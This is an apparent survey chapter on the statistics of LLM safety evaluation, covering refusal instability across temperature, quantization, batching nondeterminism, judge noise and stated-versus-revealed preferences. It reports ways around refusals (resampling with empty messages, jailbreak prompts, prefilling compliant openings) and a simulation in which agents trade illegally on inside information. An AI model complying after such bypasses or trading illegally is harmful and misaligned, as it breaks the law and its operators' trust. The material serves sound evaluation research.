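Random refusals make a threshold harder to locate, but they let researchers study how a refusal affects the user. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used them as a natural experiment. When people send a model nearly identical requests and it refuses only some of them, who gets refused depends in large part on chance. A later difference in behaviour between the users who were refused and those who weren't can then be an effect of the refusal rather than of the request.

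Kireyev applied the idea to public conversation logs from 15 models, most released in 2023 and 2024. The analysis measured whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply, adjusting for the content of the request and a score of how risky it was. In one example, two users sent Vicuna 13B the same request for a violent speech. The user who received an answer continued the conversation, and the user who received a refusal left.

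The logs covered 19 combinations of model and user group, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Unadjusted comparisons would have been misleading, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the answer. For Koala 13B, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue before the adjustment, but only 3 points less likely after it.

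The method measures users' reactions to refusals rather than the model's threshold, but it depends on how close requests are to that threshold. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of risky requests, and for nearly half of them the predicted probability of refusal was above 90%. So few comparable requests received answers that Kireyev could not estimate the effect of refusal precisely. The adjustment also assumes that it accounts for everything about a request that influences both the refusal and the user's next step, but a sign of an attempted jailbreak that the analysis overlooked could influence both.

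Some users respond to a refusal by sampling the model again. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo users, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model answer again, and the new answer often contained what the model had just refused to provide.

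## How temperature and top-p change the measurements

An evaluator who measures a refusal threshold at temperature 1 may want to know whether it also holds at 0.7, the setting a company uses in its product. If the model refuses or complies with a single token, the 50% threshold is the same at both temperatures. With longer replies the threshold can move, and the refusal rates alone are not enough to calculate how far.

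### When a threshold survives

Suppose a model can answer each request only with one token that means refusal or one that means compliance. At severity level s, the logit of refusal exceeds the logit of compliance by k(s − m). Softmax sampling divides this gap by the temperature, so the refusal rate is

$$P(s)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(s-m)/T)}$$

At level m the gap is zero, and it stays zero when divided by any temperature, so the model still refuses half the time. Changing the temperature changes only the slope, k/T.

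The severity curve fitted earlier had a midpoint of 3.4 and a slope of 2.3. If the answers used to fit it had been single tokens sampled at temperature 1, other temperatures would give the following results.

| Temperature | Refusals at level 3 | Refusals at level 4 | Level with 50% refusals | Level with 90% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 94% | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 28% | 80% | 3.4 | 4.4 |
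| 2 | 39% | 67% | 3.4 | 5.3 |

Only the level at which the model refuses half the time stays the same when the temperature changes. The 90% refusal threshold moves by almost one and a half levels between temperatures 0.5 and 2, so it can't be interpreted unless the temperature is reported with it.

Top-p also leaves the 50% point of a two-token choice in place, as long as p is above one half, but it removes the less likely token when the other token's probability is at least p. With a top-p of 0.9, a model that would otherwise refuse at least 90% of the time always refuses, so an evaluator looking for rare compliance will find none, however many answers they collect.

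### When an outcome has several openings

In the earlier example, lowering the temperature favoured compliance because the model divided its refusals between two openings. The direction reverses when a model divides its compliant replies instead. Suppose it opens with "Sorry" 40% of the time and then refuses, and opens with "Sure" or "Here" 30% of the time each and then complies. Changing the temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so the refusal rate is

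$$\frac{0.4^{1/T}}{0.4^{1/T}+2\times 0.3^{1/T}}$$

| Settings | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 37% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 47% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 61% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.5 | 57% |

The model mostly complies at temperature 1 and mostly refuses below about 0.42. Lowering top-p to 0.5 has a similar effect. "Sorry" has a probability of 40%, which is below the 50% cutoff, so the software also keeps one of the two compliant openings, which has a probability of 30%. Refusals then make up 40 of the remaining 70 percentage points.

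A more general case shows how far the threshold can move. Suppose refusals divide evenly among r openings and compliant replies among c openings, and the refusal rate at temperature 1 is q. At temperature T, the log-odds of refusal are

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)\ln\frac{r}{c}$$

The second term is zero if refusal and compliance have the same number of openings, and the threshold then does not change. With one refusal opening and two compliant ones, a model under greedy decoding always refuses any request that it refuses more than a third of the time at temperature 1. With ten compliant openings, a refusal rate of just over 9% is enough. On the severity ladder, the threshold would fall from 3.4 to 3.1 with two compliant openings and to 2.4 with ten.

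Real replies are harder to predict, because the software applies the temperature to each token, not to the whole reply. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model opens with "Sure" 40% of the time and "I" 60%, and follows "I" with "can't" 70% of the time and "can" 30%. It then refuses 42% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the share of "I" rises to 69% and the share of "can't" after it to 84%, so the model refuses 58% of the time. Applying the temperature to the three complete replies ("Sure", "I can't" and "I can") would give 48%. An evaluator who wants the refusal rate at another temperature therefore has to collect new answers at that temperature, especially if the model reasons at length before answering.

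### Preference rankings across temperatures

Temperature has affected preference rankings much less than these examples might suggest. For example, utilities fitted at different temperatures had a correlation above 0.99, as mentioned earlier. For GPT-4o, the number of answers per prompt mattered more than the temperature.

Trhlik and colleagues repeated their country comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B at five lower temperatures and compared each ranking of the 15 countries with the ranking at temperature 1. The average rank correlation was 0.976 at temperature zero and at least 0.992 at the other four. The typical country moved by about half a place at zero and a fifth of a place at the others. This result did not follow from the argument about one-token answers, because the model reasoned before each choice. The shift may have been larger at zero partly because the researchers asked each question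 only once there, compared with 20 times at the other temperatures.

The effects of context also persisted at lower temperatures. At temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, between 25 and 31 of 60 tests showed a significant difference between contexts, compared with 22 at temperature 1. Researchers therefore cannot expect a lower temperature to remove the differences between a news article and a Reddit post.

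*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* reports similar robustness when models state probabilities for many options at once. The options with the highest stated probabilities were largely the same at different temperatures and under greedy decoding. The study separates these top options from the long tail of unlikely ones, and notes that the boundary depends on temperature.

Low temperatures can hide a model's preferences when it has a position bias. In the earlier example, a model prefers x to y by 0.5 in log-odds, and being listed first adds 2 to an option's log-odds. Averaged over both orders, the model picks x 55% of the time at temperature 1, 52% at 0.5 and exactly 50% at zero, where it always picks the first option. Under greedy decoding, every pair whose true gap is smaller than the position effect looks like a tie.

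The average compliance rate can also stay the same while the model's consistency on each request changes. Suppose a model answers with a single token and, at temperature 1, complies with one request 20% of the time and another 80% of the time. At temperature 0.5, these rates become 6% and 94%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the chance that two answers to the same request differ falls from 32% to 11%.

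### Refusals under twenty configurations

Larsen measured this kind of instability directly, in a study first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. The study tested four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections. Each model answered every request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each temperature and without top-p. This gave 20 answers per request from each model, and 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each one as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

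The study's stability index is the share of a request's answers that carry the most common label. A request with 16 refusals and 4 partial answers scores 0.8, and Larsen calls any request that scores below 0.8 unstable. The flip rate is the share of requests whose answers receive more than one label.

| Model | Flip rate at 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
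| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Flips became more common as the temperature rose, although Qwen 3 8B levelled off after 0.3. The flips at temperature zero cannot come from random token selection. The average index fell only from 0.977 at zero to 0.942 at 1, because the models refused most requests every time. Over all 20 answers, between 7% and 12% of requests were unstable, depending on the model. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, and requests about self-harm the most.

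Stricter models were not more stable. Qwen 3 8B refused most often, in 92.5% of answers, but was among the least stable models, while Gemma refused least often, in 78.5%, and was the most stable. Within each model, requests that drew more compliance had lower stability, which Larsen interprets as wavering on borderline requests. Part of this pattern follows from how stability is calculated. When a model refuses most requests every time, those requests score a perfect 1, and a few compliant answers to any other request must lower that request's score.

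Using Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, Larsen also estimated how many answers an evaluator needs to match the majority label of the full set at least 97% of the time. One answer was enough under greedy decoding, and three were enough at temperature 0.3. At temperatures 0.7 and 1, three answers matched only 96.0% and 94.8% of the time, so the evaluator needed all five. With answers pooled over the four temperatures, the evaluator needed ten.

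These sample sizes are enough to find the majority label but far too small to estimate a refusal rate. If a model complies with a request 30% of the time, a majority vote over many answers will record a refusal and hide the risk. The five-answer figure is 100% by definition because it compares the full set with itself.

Larsen estimated how many attempts a person repeating a request would make before a model first complies. The median was two, but this covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%) that had at least one compliant answer. For each of the other 87%, none of the 20 answers complied, but the true compliance rate could still be several per cent.

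### What the flip rates mix together

Some of the flips come from how the judges labelled the answers. The two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the answers that both of them read, but most of these were clear refusals. Of the 2,915 answers that Claude labelled as compliance, the Llama judge agreed on only 49% and labelled 32% as refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate was 32% with the Llama judge and 27.3% with Claude. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the combined flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. That drop can't all be attributed to judge error, because judges are most likely to disagree about answers that really are borderline.

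Claude also judged the answers at its default temperature of 1, so its own sampling noise may have added flips. An evaluator can avoid this noise by using greedy decoding for the judge where the service allows it.

The flip rate also depends on the use of three labels. Averaged over the four models, it was 24.9%. If partial answers count as refusals, it drops to 11.4%, so more than half of the flips were only between partial answers and refusals. If partial answers count as compliance, the rate is 17.8%.

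Pooling answers equally across four temperatures also does not reflect what users see, since a product normally runs at one temperature. The flip rates within each temperature are more useful, but they are based on five answers per request.

Sampling more answers per request raises the flip rate, even if the model's behavior doesn't change. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, five answers will include a flip 23% of the time, 20 answers 64% and 100 answers 99%. With enough answers, the flip rate approaches the share of requests on which the model ever varies. The stability index has the same problem to a lesser degree. A model that refuses half the time scores 0.69 on average with five answers and 0.59 with 20.

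A better measure is the chance that two answers to the same request have different labels. If k of n answers are refusals, an unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

For the request with 5% compliance, the true value is 9.5%, and collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise without raising it.

At high temperatures, evaluators can mistake incoherent text for caution. Compliance in Larsen's study was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, and Larsen suggests that some replies at that temperature may have been too garbled to help anyone. The study did not check this. Labeling incoherent answers separately would show how often this happens and keep evaluators from counting them as refusals.

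Larsen recommends low temperatures for products where safety matters, because sampling at low temperatures makes a model's decisions more consistent. But if the model is most likely to comply with a dangerous request, greedy decoding may make it comply every time.

### Temperature and quantization together

Companies often quantize a model before they release it, which means rounding its trained weights to fewer bits to save memory and money. Unlike temperature, which only rescales the gaps between logits, quantization changes the logits themselves, so it can move a threshold even for one-token answers.

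Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models with weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six judge models labeled the roughly 322,000 responses. Reducing the weights to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

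Temperature had a larger effect on consistency. In the most vulnerable models, the decision flip rate reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average success rate of attacks changed only modestly. The two settings generally did not worsen each other's effects. Prasad and Pal conclude that reports on models used at high temperatures should include stability over several samples as well as the average.

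One quantized copy of a model can show a real change even when the average is stable. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their quantized copies under greedy decoding. The 8-bit copies changed the label on 3% to 10% of requests, but the changes nearly cancelled out, and the overall rate of harmful answers moved by at most about one percentage point. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B, however, complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The label switched away from compliance on 54 prompts and towards it on 13.

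Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits could raise or lower its rate of harmful replies, depending on the model and the test. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content more often than the original (24.2% of cases versus 18.0%). Random weight changes of the same size as the rounding errors had almost no effect on average, so the shifts came from the specific rounding errors. To find such a shift, an evaluator has to send the same requests to both versions and compare the two rates. Counting changed labels would have falsely flagged the harmless 8-bit copies.

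### Discriminability also changes with temperature

Evaluators can't assume that discriminability is comparable between models tested at different temperatures. Raising the temperature looks a little like moving a model's criterion for refusing, but it has other effects too.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the idea on factual questions. Three models each answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2, for a total of 168,000 trials. Cacioli measured a model's confidence by the average log-probability per token of its answer, and defined discriminability as how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. One measure of discriminability is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

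The criterion rose with temperature, as expected, but the AUC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15. The models did not know more at high temperatures, and the accuracy of Llama 3 8B without chat training fell from 59.2% to 33.6% on one set of questions. Cacioli explains that temperature changes which answer the model gives, and so changes the trial itself, whereas a person with a new criterion still judges the same stimulus.

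The result is less clear with another measure of discriminability. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the AUC rose from 0.738 to 0.809, but a version of d' that allows for unequal variation rose only from 1.43 to 1.50, with overlapping confidence intervals.

For refusals, by contrast, a higher temperature is likely to reduce discriminability (d'). Suppose a model answers with one token, and its logit gap in favour of refusing is 2 for every unsafe request and −3 for every safe one. At temperature 1, it refuses 88% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones, which gives a d' of 2.85 and a criterion of 0.25. At temperature 2, it refuses 73% and 18%, so d' falls to 1.52 and the criterion to 0.15. The logits are the same in both cases, so the drop in d' comes entirely from the extra randomness. Comparing d' between two models is therefore fair only at the same temperature.

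### A scenario in which greedy decoding misleads

The largest reported effect of temperature comes from a simulation that tests whether a model acting as a trading agent trades illegally on inside information. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested seven models on it at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each temperature and no top-p truncation.

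| Model | Share of runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at temperature 0, 53.3% at 0.6, lower above that |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at temperature 0, about 30% from 0.7 upwards |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59% to 76%, falling slightly as temperature rises |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% throughout |

An evaluator who used only greedy decoding would have rated DeepSeek fairly safe and missed a violation rate ten times as high. The 48-point rise is much larger than the differences of 3 to 10 points that Libert and colleagues found between repeated batches of 300 runs. The rise also reflects more than a loss of certainty. In a choice between two one-token answers, the less likely answer can only become more likely as the temperature rises, and its probability never passes 50%. DeepSeek's later decline, unless it is noise, must therefore come from the longer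 text in which the model makes its decision.

The three models with no violations show that temperature does not always matter. They had none in 300 runs, so their violation rate at any one temperature is probably below 1%. Libert and colleagues point out that the scenario was already public and these models may have learned to recognise it, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

### Choosing the settings

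An evaluator making a claim about how a product behaves should use that product's settings, including its temperature, top-p and quantization. Developers recommend different defaults, which can hide much of a model's variation. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) lists the recommended values it used for three open-weight models. The last column below gives the probability that one of two possible tokens must have at temperature 1 for the software to choose it every time, assuming the software applies temperature before top-p.

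| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Share that becomes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 0.7 | 0.8 | 73% or more |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 85% or more |
| Seed-OSS-36B Instruct | 1.1 | 0.95 | 96% or more |

With the first model's settings, a 75 to 25 preference between two one-token answers would be measured as 100 to 0. That result accurately describes what a customer who uses those settings would see, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know how strong the preference is.

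Claims about the model's own distribution should be tested at temperature 1 with no top-p or other truncation, because the software then samples from the probabilities the network computes. If the answers are single tokens and the logits are available, one reading at these settings also gives the choice probability at every other temperature. For longer answers, each temperature needs its own sample.

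Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose its temperature, so a safety evaluator should test several temperatures and report the highest rate of harmful answers next to the rate at the recommended settings. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the test is worth repeating at that temperature with newly sampled answers.

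## Variation that remains at temperature zero

Under greedy decoding, the same prompt should always produce the same text, but often it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared only 78 times.

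### How rounding changes the text

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Every logit is the result of many long sums, so a different order can change it slightly.

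Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's answers vary at temperature zero mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, may split up a sum differently when the batch is larger or smaller, which can change the result. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. A common explanation is that the processors in a graphics chip (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but a GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result.

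Most of these differences have no effect because the most probable token stays the same. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a recipe calls for "sugar, flour, and", and the model gives "eggs" a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%. A tiny rounding difference can put "butter" first, and the model then continues from a different word. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers shared their first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and later near-ties split the answers further.

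Rounding differences are more likely to change the result when a model reasons at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a model's reasoning can change the reasoning that follows and affect its accuracy. The number and type of GPUs also affect the result.

Rounding is mainly a problem for greedy decoding. In the recipe example, it changes the greedy choice from always "eggs" to always "butter", but at temperature 1 it changes the share of "eggs" by only 0.1 percentage points. Investigators who estimate choice probabilities from samples at temperature 1 can usually ignore rounding.

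### Kernels that remove the variation

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the kernels increased the time needed to generate 1,000 short texts from 26 seconds to 42.

The open-source server vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode, which can cause much less slowdown. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured a slowdown of about 4% with Qwen3 4B. Rane ran the model with greedy decoding on 3,380 benchmark questions, then restarted the server or changed the order of the requests and compared the results.

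| Server mode and change | Texts that differed | Right-or-wrong grades that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Default, after a restart | 24.6% | 1.4% |
| Default, after reordering the requests | 29.0% | 1.7% |
| Batch-invariant, after either change | 0% | 0% |

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability, and the default results show why each needs a separate test. The output was not identical for about a quarter of the texts, but the grade, which is what a benchmark records, almost always stayed the same. In a refusal study, the equivalent measure is the share of labels that change. Neither figure measures whether the output distribution is stable. Testing that requires comparing how often each outcome occurs in repeated samples.

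Rounding noise can also mislead someone who wants to know whether a software change has affected a model. Rane made three identical default runs and found that 25 to 62 grades changed between runs, depending on which two were compared. When Rane used the pair with 25 changes as the baseline, the test wrongly flagged the third run as a real change. Rane therefore recommends at least three baseline runs, or batch-invariant mode.

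### Refusals under batching

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether batching can turn a refusal into compliance. It compares answers to the same prompt under different batch conditions, always with greedy decoding. It also includes ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions to check whether safety labels are unusually fragile.

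In the first experiment, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, automated scoring found changed labels in 0.51% of safety comparisons and 0.14% of ordinary ones. One reviewer read 63 candidate changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision. Kadadekar puts the corrected safety rate at about 0.16%. That is close to the uncorrected rate for ordinary questions, so the scorer may have caused much of the apparent difference.

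An extension to 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than others. Safety labels changed at rates from 0% to 2.39%, and models whose wording changed more also had more label changes, with a correlation of 0.91. Kadadekar suggests using changes in wording to screen for fragile models. But the correlation may be inflated, because the extension relied on automated pattern matching, and rewording can cause the same scoring errors that the reviewer had found.

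The direction of the changes was also inconsistent. In the 15-model extension, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In an experiment that varied which other requests shared the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers.

Kadadekar then reran 55 comparisons whose labels had changed before. With standard vLLM, 22 of the labels changed again. With batch-invariant mode, none of the labels or text changed. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those 22 changes, but 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often refusals change, because Kadadekar chose comparisons whose labels had already changed.

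### The judge model as a second source of noise

Some of the flips that Larsen found at temperature zero may have come from the judge model, whose verdict on the same answer can also vary.

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found this problem in aisev, the open-source evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1. Over 20 identical runs, items near the boundary switched between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50%. A developer could pass or fail such an item by luck, which matters if the verdict decides whether a model can be released.

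Setting the temperature to zero reduced the switching but did not eliminate it. Even when Tamba restricted the judge to its single most likely token, its verdict still changed on one or two of seven borderline items. The study made 690 calls across two providers, but seven borderline items cannot show how common such cases are in a full evaluation.

Variation at temperature zero may be rare. In *The Safety Operator (2026)*, a judge graded each answer five times at temperature zero and gave the same grade every time in 99.79% of cases. Its grades varied on 0.38% of answers to harmful prompts and 0.04% of answers to harmless ones. *Safer or Luckier? (2025)* also found that safety judges can change their votes at temperature zero, and explains that this happens when a judge sees two answers as about equally safe. It recommends repeating the judgment and averaging the results.

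Averages are more stable than single verdicts. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features (2026)* describes a judge that scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1, yet the average scores ranked the answers about equally well at every temperature. In *When Rubrics Fail (2026)*, researchers regraded a full set of medical answers on another day and found that some verdicts changed but the overall conclusions did not.

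### Separating judge noise from model noise

To measure the judge's noise, an evaluator saves a set of answers and has the judge grade each one several times in separate calls. To measure the total noise, the evaluator generates new answers to the same request and grades those. The difference between the two is the noise that comes from the model.

Let q be the probability that the judge labels a particular answer a refusal, and let p be the average of q over all the answers the model might give to one request. Two grades of the same answer disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and grades of two separate answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over answers gives

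$$2p(1-p)=\mathbb{E}[2q(1-q)]+2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The first term on the right is judge noise, and the second comes from differences between answers.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are clear refusals that the judge always labels as refusals, and the other 10% are borderline answers that the judge labels as refusals half the time. The judge's labels for two separate answers will differ 9.5% of the time, and its labels for the same answer graded twice will differ 5% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency therefore comes from the judge.

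Grading new answers usually improves the estimate of the refusal rate more than regrading the same ones. In this example, grading 100 answers once each gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, while grading 20 answers five times each gives 3.7. Regrading a small subset is enough to measure the judge's noise, but it cannot reveal errors that the judge repeats every time, so people still need to check some of the labels.

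*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs (2026)* shows why both checks are necessary. It regraded saved answers five times and also ran the whole greedy evaluation twice on four versions of a model. At most one answer in 100 was identical in the two runs, and the ranking of the four versions by number of unsafe answers changed between runs. Regrading alone would not have revealed these differences. The grading script also counted a failed call to the judge as a safe answer and did not save the number of failures, so failed calls could account for some of the apparent safety.

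### When the temperature cannot be set

Many current models no longer accept a temperature of zero, whether used as the model under test or as the judge. The restriction on Claude Opus 5 now also applies to Anthropic's smaller models. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), code that sets temperature or top-p for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. The notes indicate that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts custom values.

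Some services ignore the temperature setting without returning an error, so the investigator may not notice. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' models, ignores temperature and top-p for Claude Opus 4.7, and Google Cloud does the same for Gemini 3.6 Flash. When a model answers without reasoning first, the investigator can check for this by requesting the same long text 20 times at temperature zero. Rounding noise usually leaves the openings identical, as in the Feynman test, so texts that differ from the first few words suggest that the service has ignored the setting.

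*Beyond Unit Tests (2026)* had OpenAI models grade the homework of 23 students five times. The models' confidence labels changed between runs for 7.9% of questions with GPT-5 and 9.7% with GPT-5 mini, both of which require a temperature of at least 1. None changed with GPT-4.1, which can run at zero. The models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. An evaluator who has to use a model that can't run at zero can have it grade each answer several times and report how often the grades disagree.

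Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, is another setting that can change unnoticed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives the default as "none". Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a default of medium, down from high on Claude Opus 5, and users cannot turn reasoning off in the newer model. If investigators compare the two Claude models without setting the effort, the models will also differ in how much they reason. OpenRouter ignored its reasoning-effort setting for recent Claude models until June 2026, so earlier studies that set it through OpenRouter may still have used the default.

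### Changes behind the same model name

Joshi and colleagues warn that a provider can replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI has offered a system fingerprint, a code returned with each answer, to help users notice changes to its systems. Other changes are public but easy to miss. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from three already released models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that identifies AI-generated text. If the watermark affects which tokens the software selects, as many watermarks do, samples from before and after its introduction come from different distributions.

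An investigator can look for such changes by running the same control prompts at the start and end of a study. Prompts with nearly even choice probabilities are the most sensitive, but with 100 answers per run, an option's share of the answers must still shift by about 14 percentage points for the difference on a single prompt to be significant. Mixing the calls for all models and conditions in random order protects better, because a change during the study then affects every condition about equally.

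### What to record

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date and time of each call, and any system fingerprint | The provider may change the model behind a name |
| The service, including any intermediary | Some services ignore settings without an error |
| All prompts and settings, including defaults | Defaults differ between models and can change |
| For a model run locally: software version, GPU type and number, batch size, numerical precision and kernel mode | Each can change a greedy answer |
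| The judge's version, instructions, settings and number of grades per answer | The judge adds its own noise |
| Every answer, grade, failed call and stop reason | Others can regrade the answers and count filtered requests separately |

Numerical precision is another source of variation, even when average performance looks unchanged. In batch-invariant mode, Rane found that storing the model's intermediate results in an 8-bit format changed 3.9% of grades, and storing the weights in 8 bits changed 3.4%. The seven other settings Rane tested didn't alter the precision, and no grades changed. With either 8-bit format, overall accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point because most of the changes cancelled out.

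Once a provider withdraws a model, outside researchers can no longer collect new answers from it, but they can still regrade the answers they saved. Anthropic, for example, scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its service on 30 November 2026.

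## Comparing what models say with what they do

A model's stated preferences may not predict its behaviour, even when they are measured precisely. To test whether they do, an investigator asks the model about a set of items, gives it a task that involves the same items, and correlates the two sets of scores. The questions and the task must be in separate conversations so that the model cannot see its earlier answers.

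### How noise lowers the correlation

Suppose a model rates 50 charities and then advises users on which ones to support. Each charity gets one score from the ratings and one from the advice. Both contain sampling noise, so they will differ somewhat even if they reflect the same preference. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the items. To estimate it, an investigator can split the answers at random into two halves, score every item from each half, and correlate the results. If the halves correlate at h, the reliability of the full set is 2h/(1 + h).

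In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how unreliable scores weaken a correlation. If the reliabilities are R_x and R_y, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the two tasks have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.42, or about 0.58. Someone who saw only the 0.58 might conclude that the model follows its stated preferences only loosely. Dividing 0.58 by √0.42 recovers the true correlation. Collecting four times as many answers in both tasks would raise the reliabilities to about 0.90 and 0.86, and the observed correlation to 0.79.

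The correction removes only random noise. A position bias that recurs in every repeat counts as reliable variance, and if it affects both tasks in the same way, it can raise the correlation between them. Contreras (2026) warns in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* that the corrected figure also depends heavily on the reliability estimates. Contreras asked 25 models 300 questions about their own behaviour, 30 times each, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary answers for the same traits.

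The correlation between self-description and human rating averaged 0.09 over five traits. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, and correcting for the low reliability of the human ratings (0.31) raised it to 0.71. The corrected value would be 0.88 if the reliability were 0.2, and 0.56 if it were 0.5. For guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, the correlation was −0.14 before correction and −0.18 after. The human ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five, so noise is a poor explanation for that result. These correlations compare models with each other, so a single model's stated preferences among charities or tasks could still predict its choices.

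### General principles and concrete scenarios

*Alignment Revisited* compares each model's answers to general questions with its choices in concrete scenarios. It put 23 general questions to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and paraphrased each ten times. It then gave the models scenarios in which each option matched one of two competing principles. The gap is the absolute difference between a principle's share of the general answers and its share of the scenario choices, and it averaged 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini. The study left Claude out of this comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average.

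Some of the gap is noise, because each share is estimated from only a few answers. If a model's true share were 50% in both settings and each estimate came from ten answers, the two estimates would differ by 18 points on average. Averaging over more questions does not remove this error, because absolute differences are never negative and so cannot cancel out. But noise cannot plausibly explain the largest gap, which came from a question about risk where GPT-4.1 always favoured one principle when asked in general and the other in every scenario.

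The scenarios also do not always test the principle the model endorsed. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five pedestrians. It chose not to swerve when doing so would hit two people. The study counts this as a deviation, although the general question did not mention sacrificing two.

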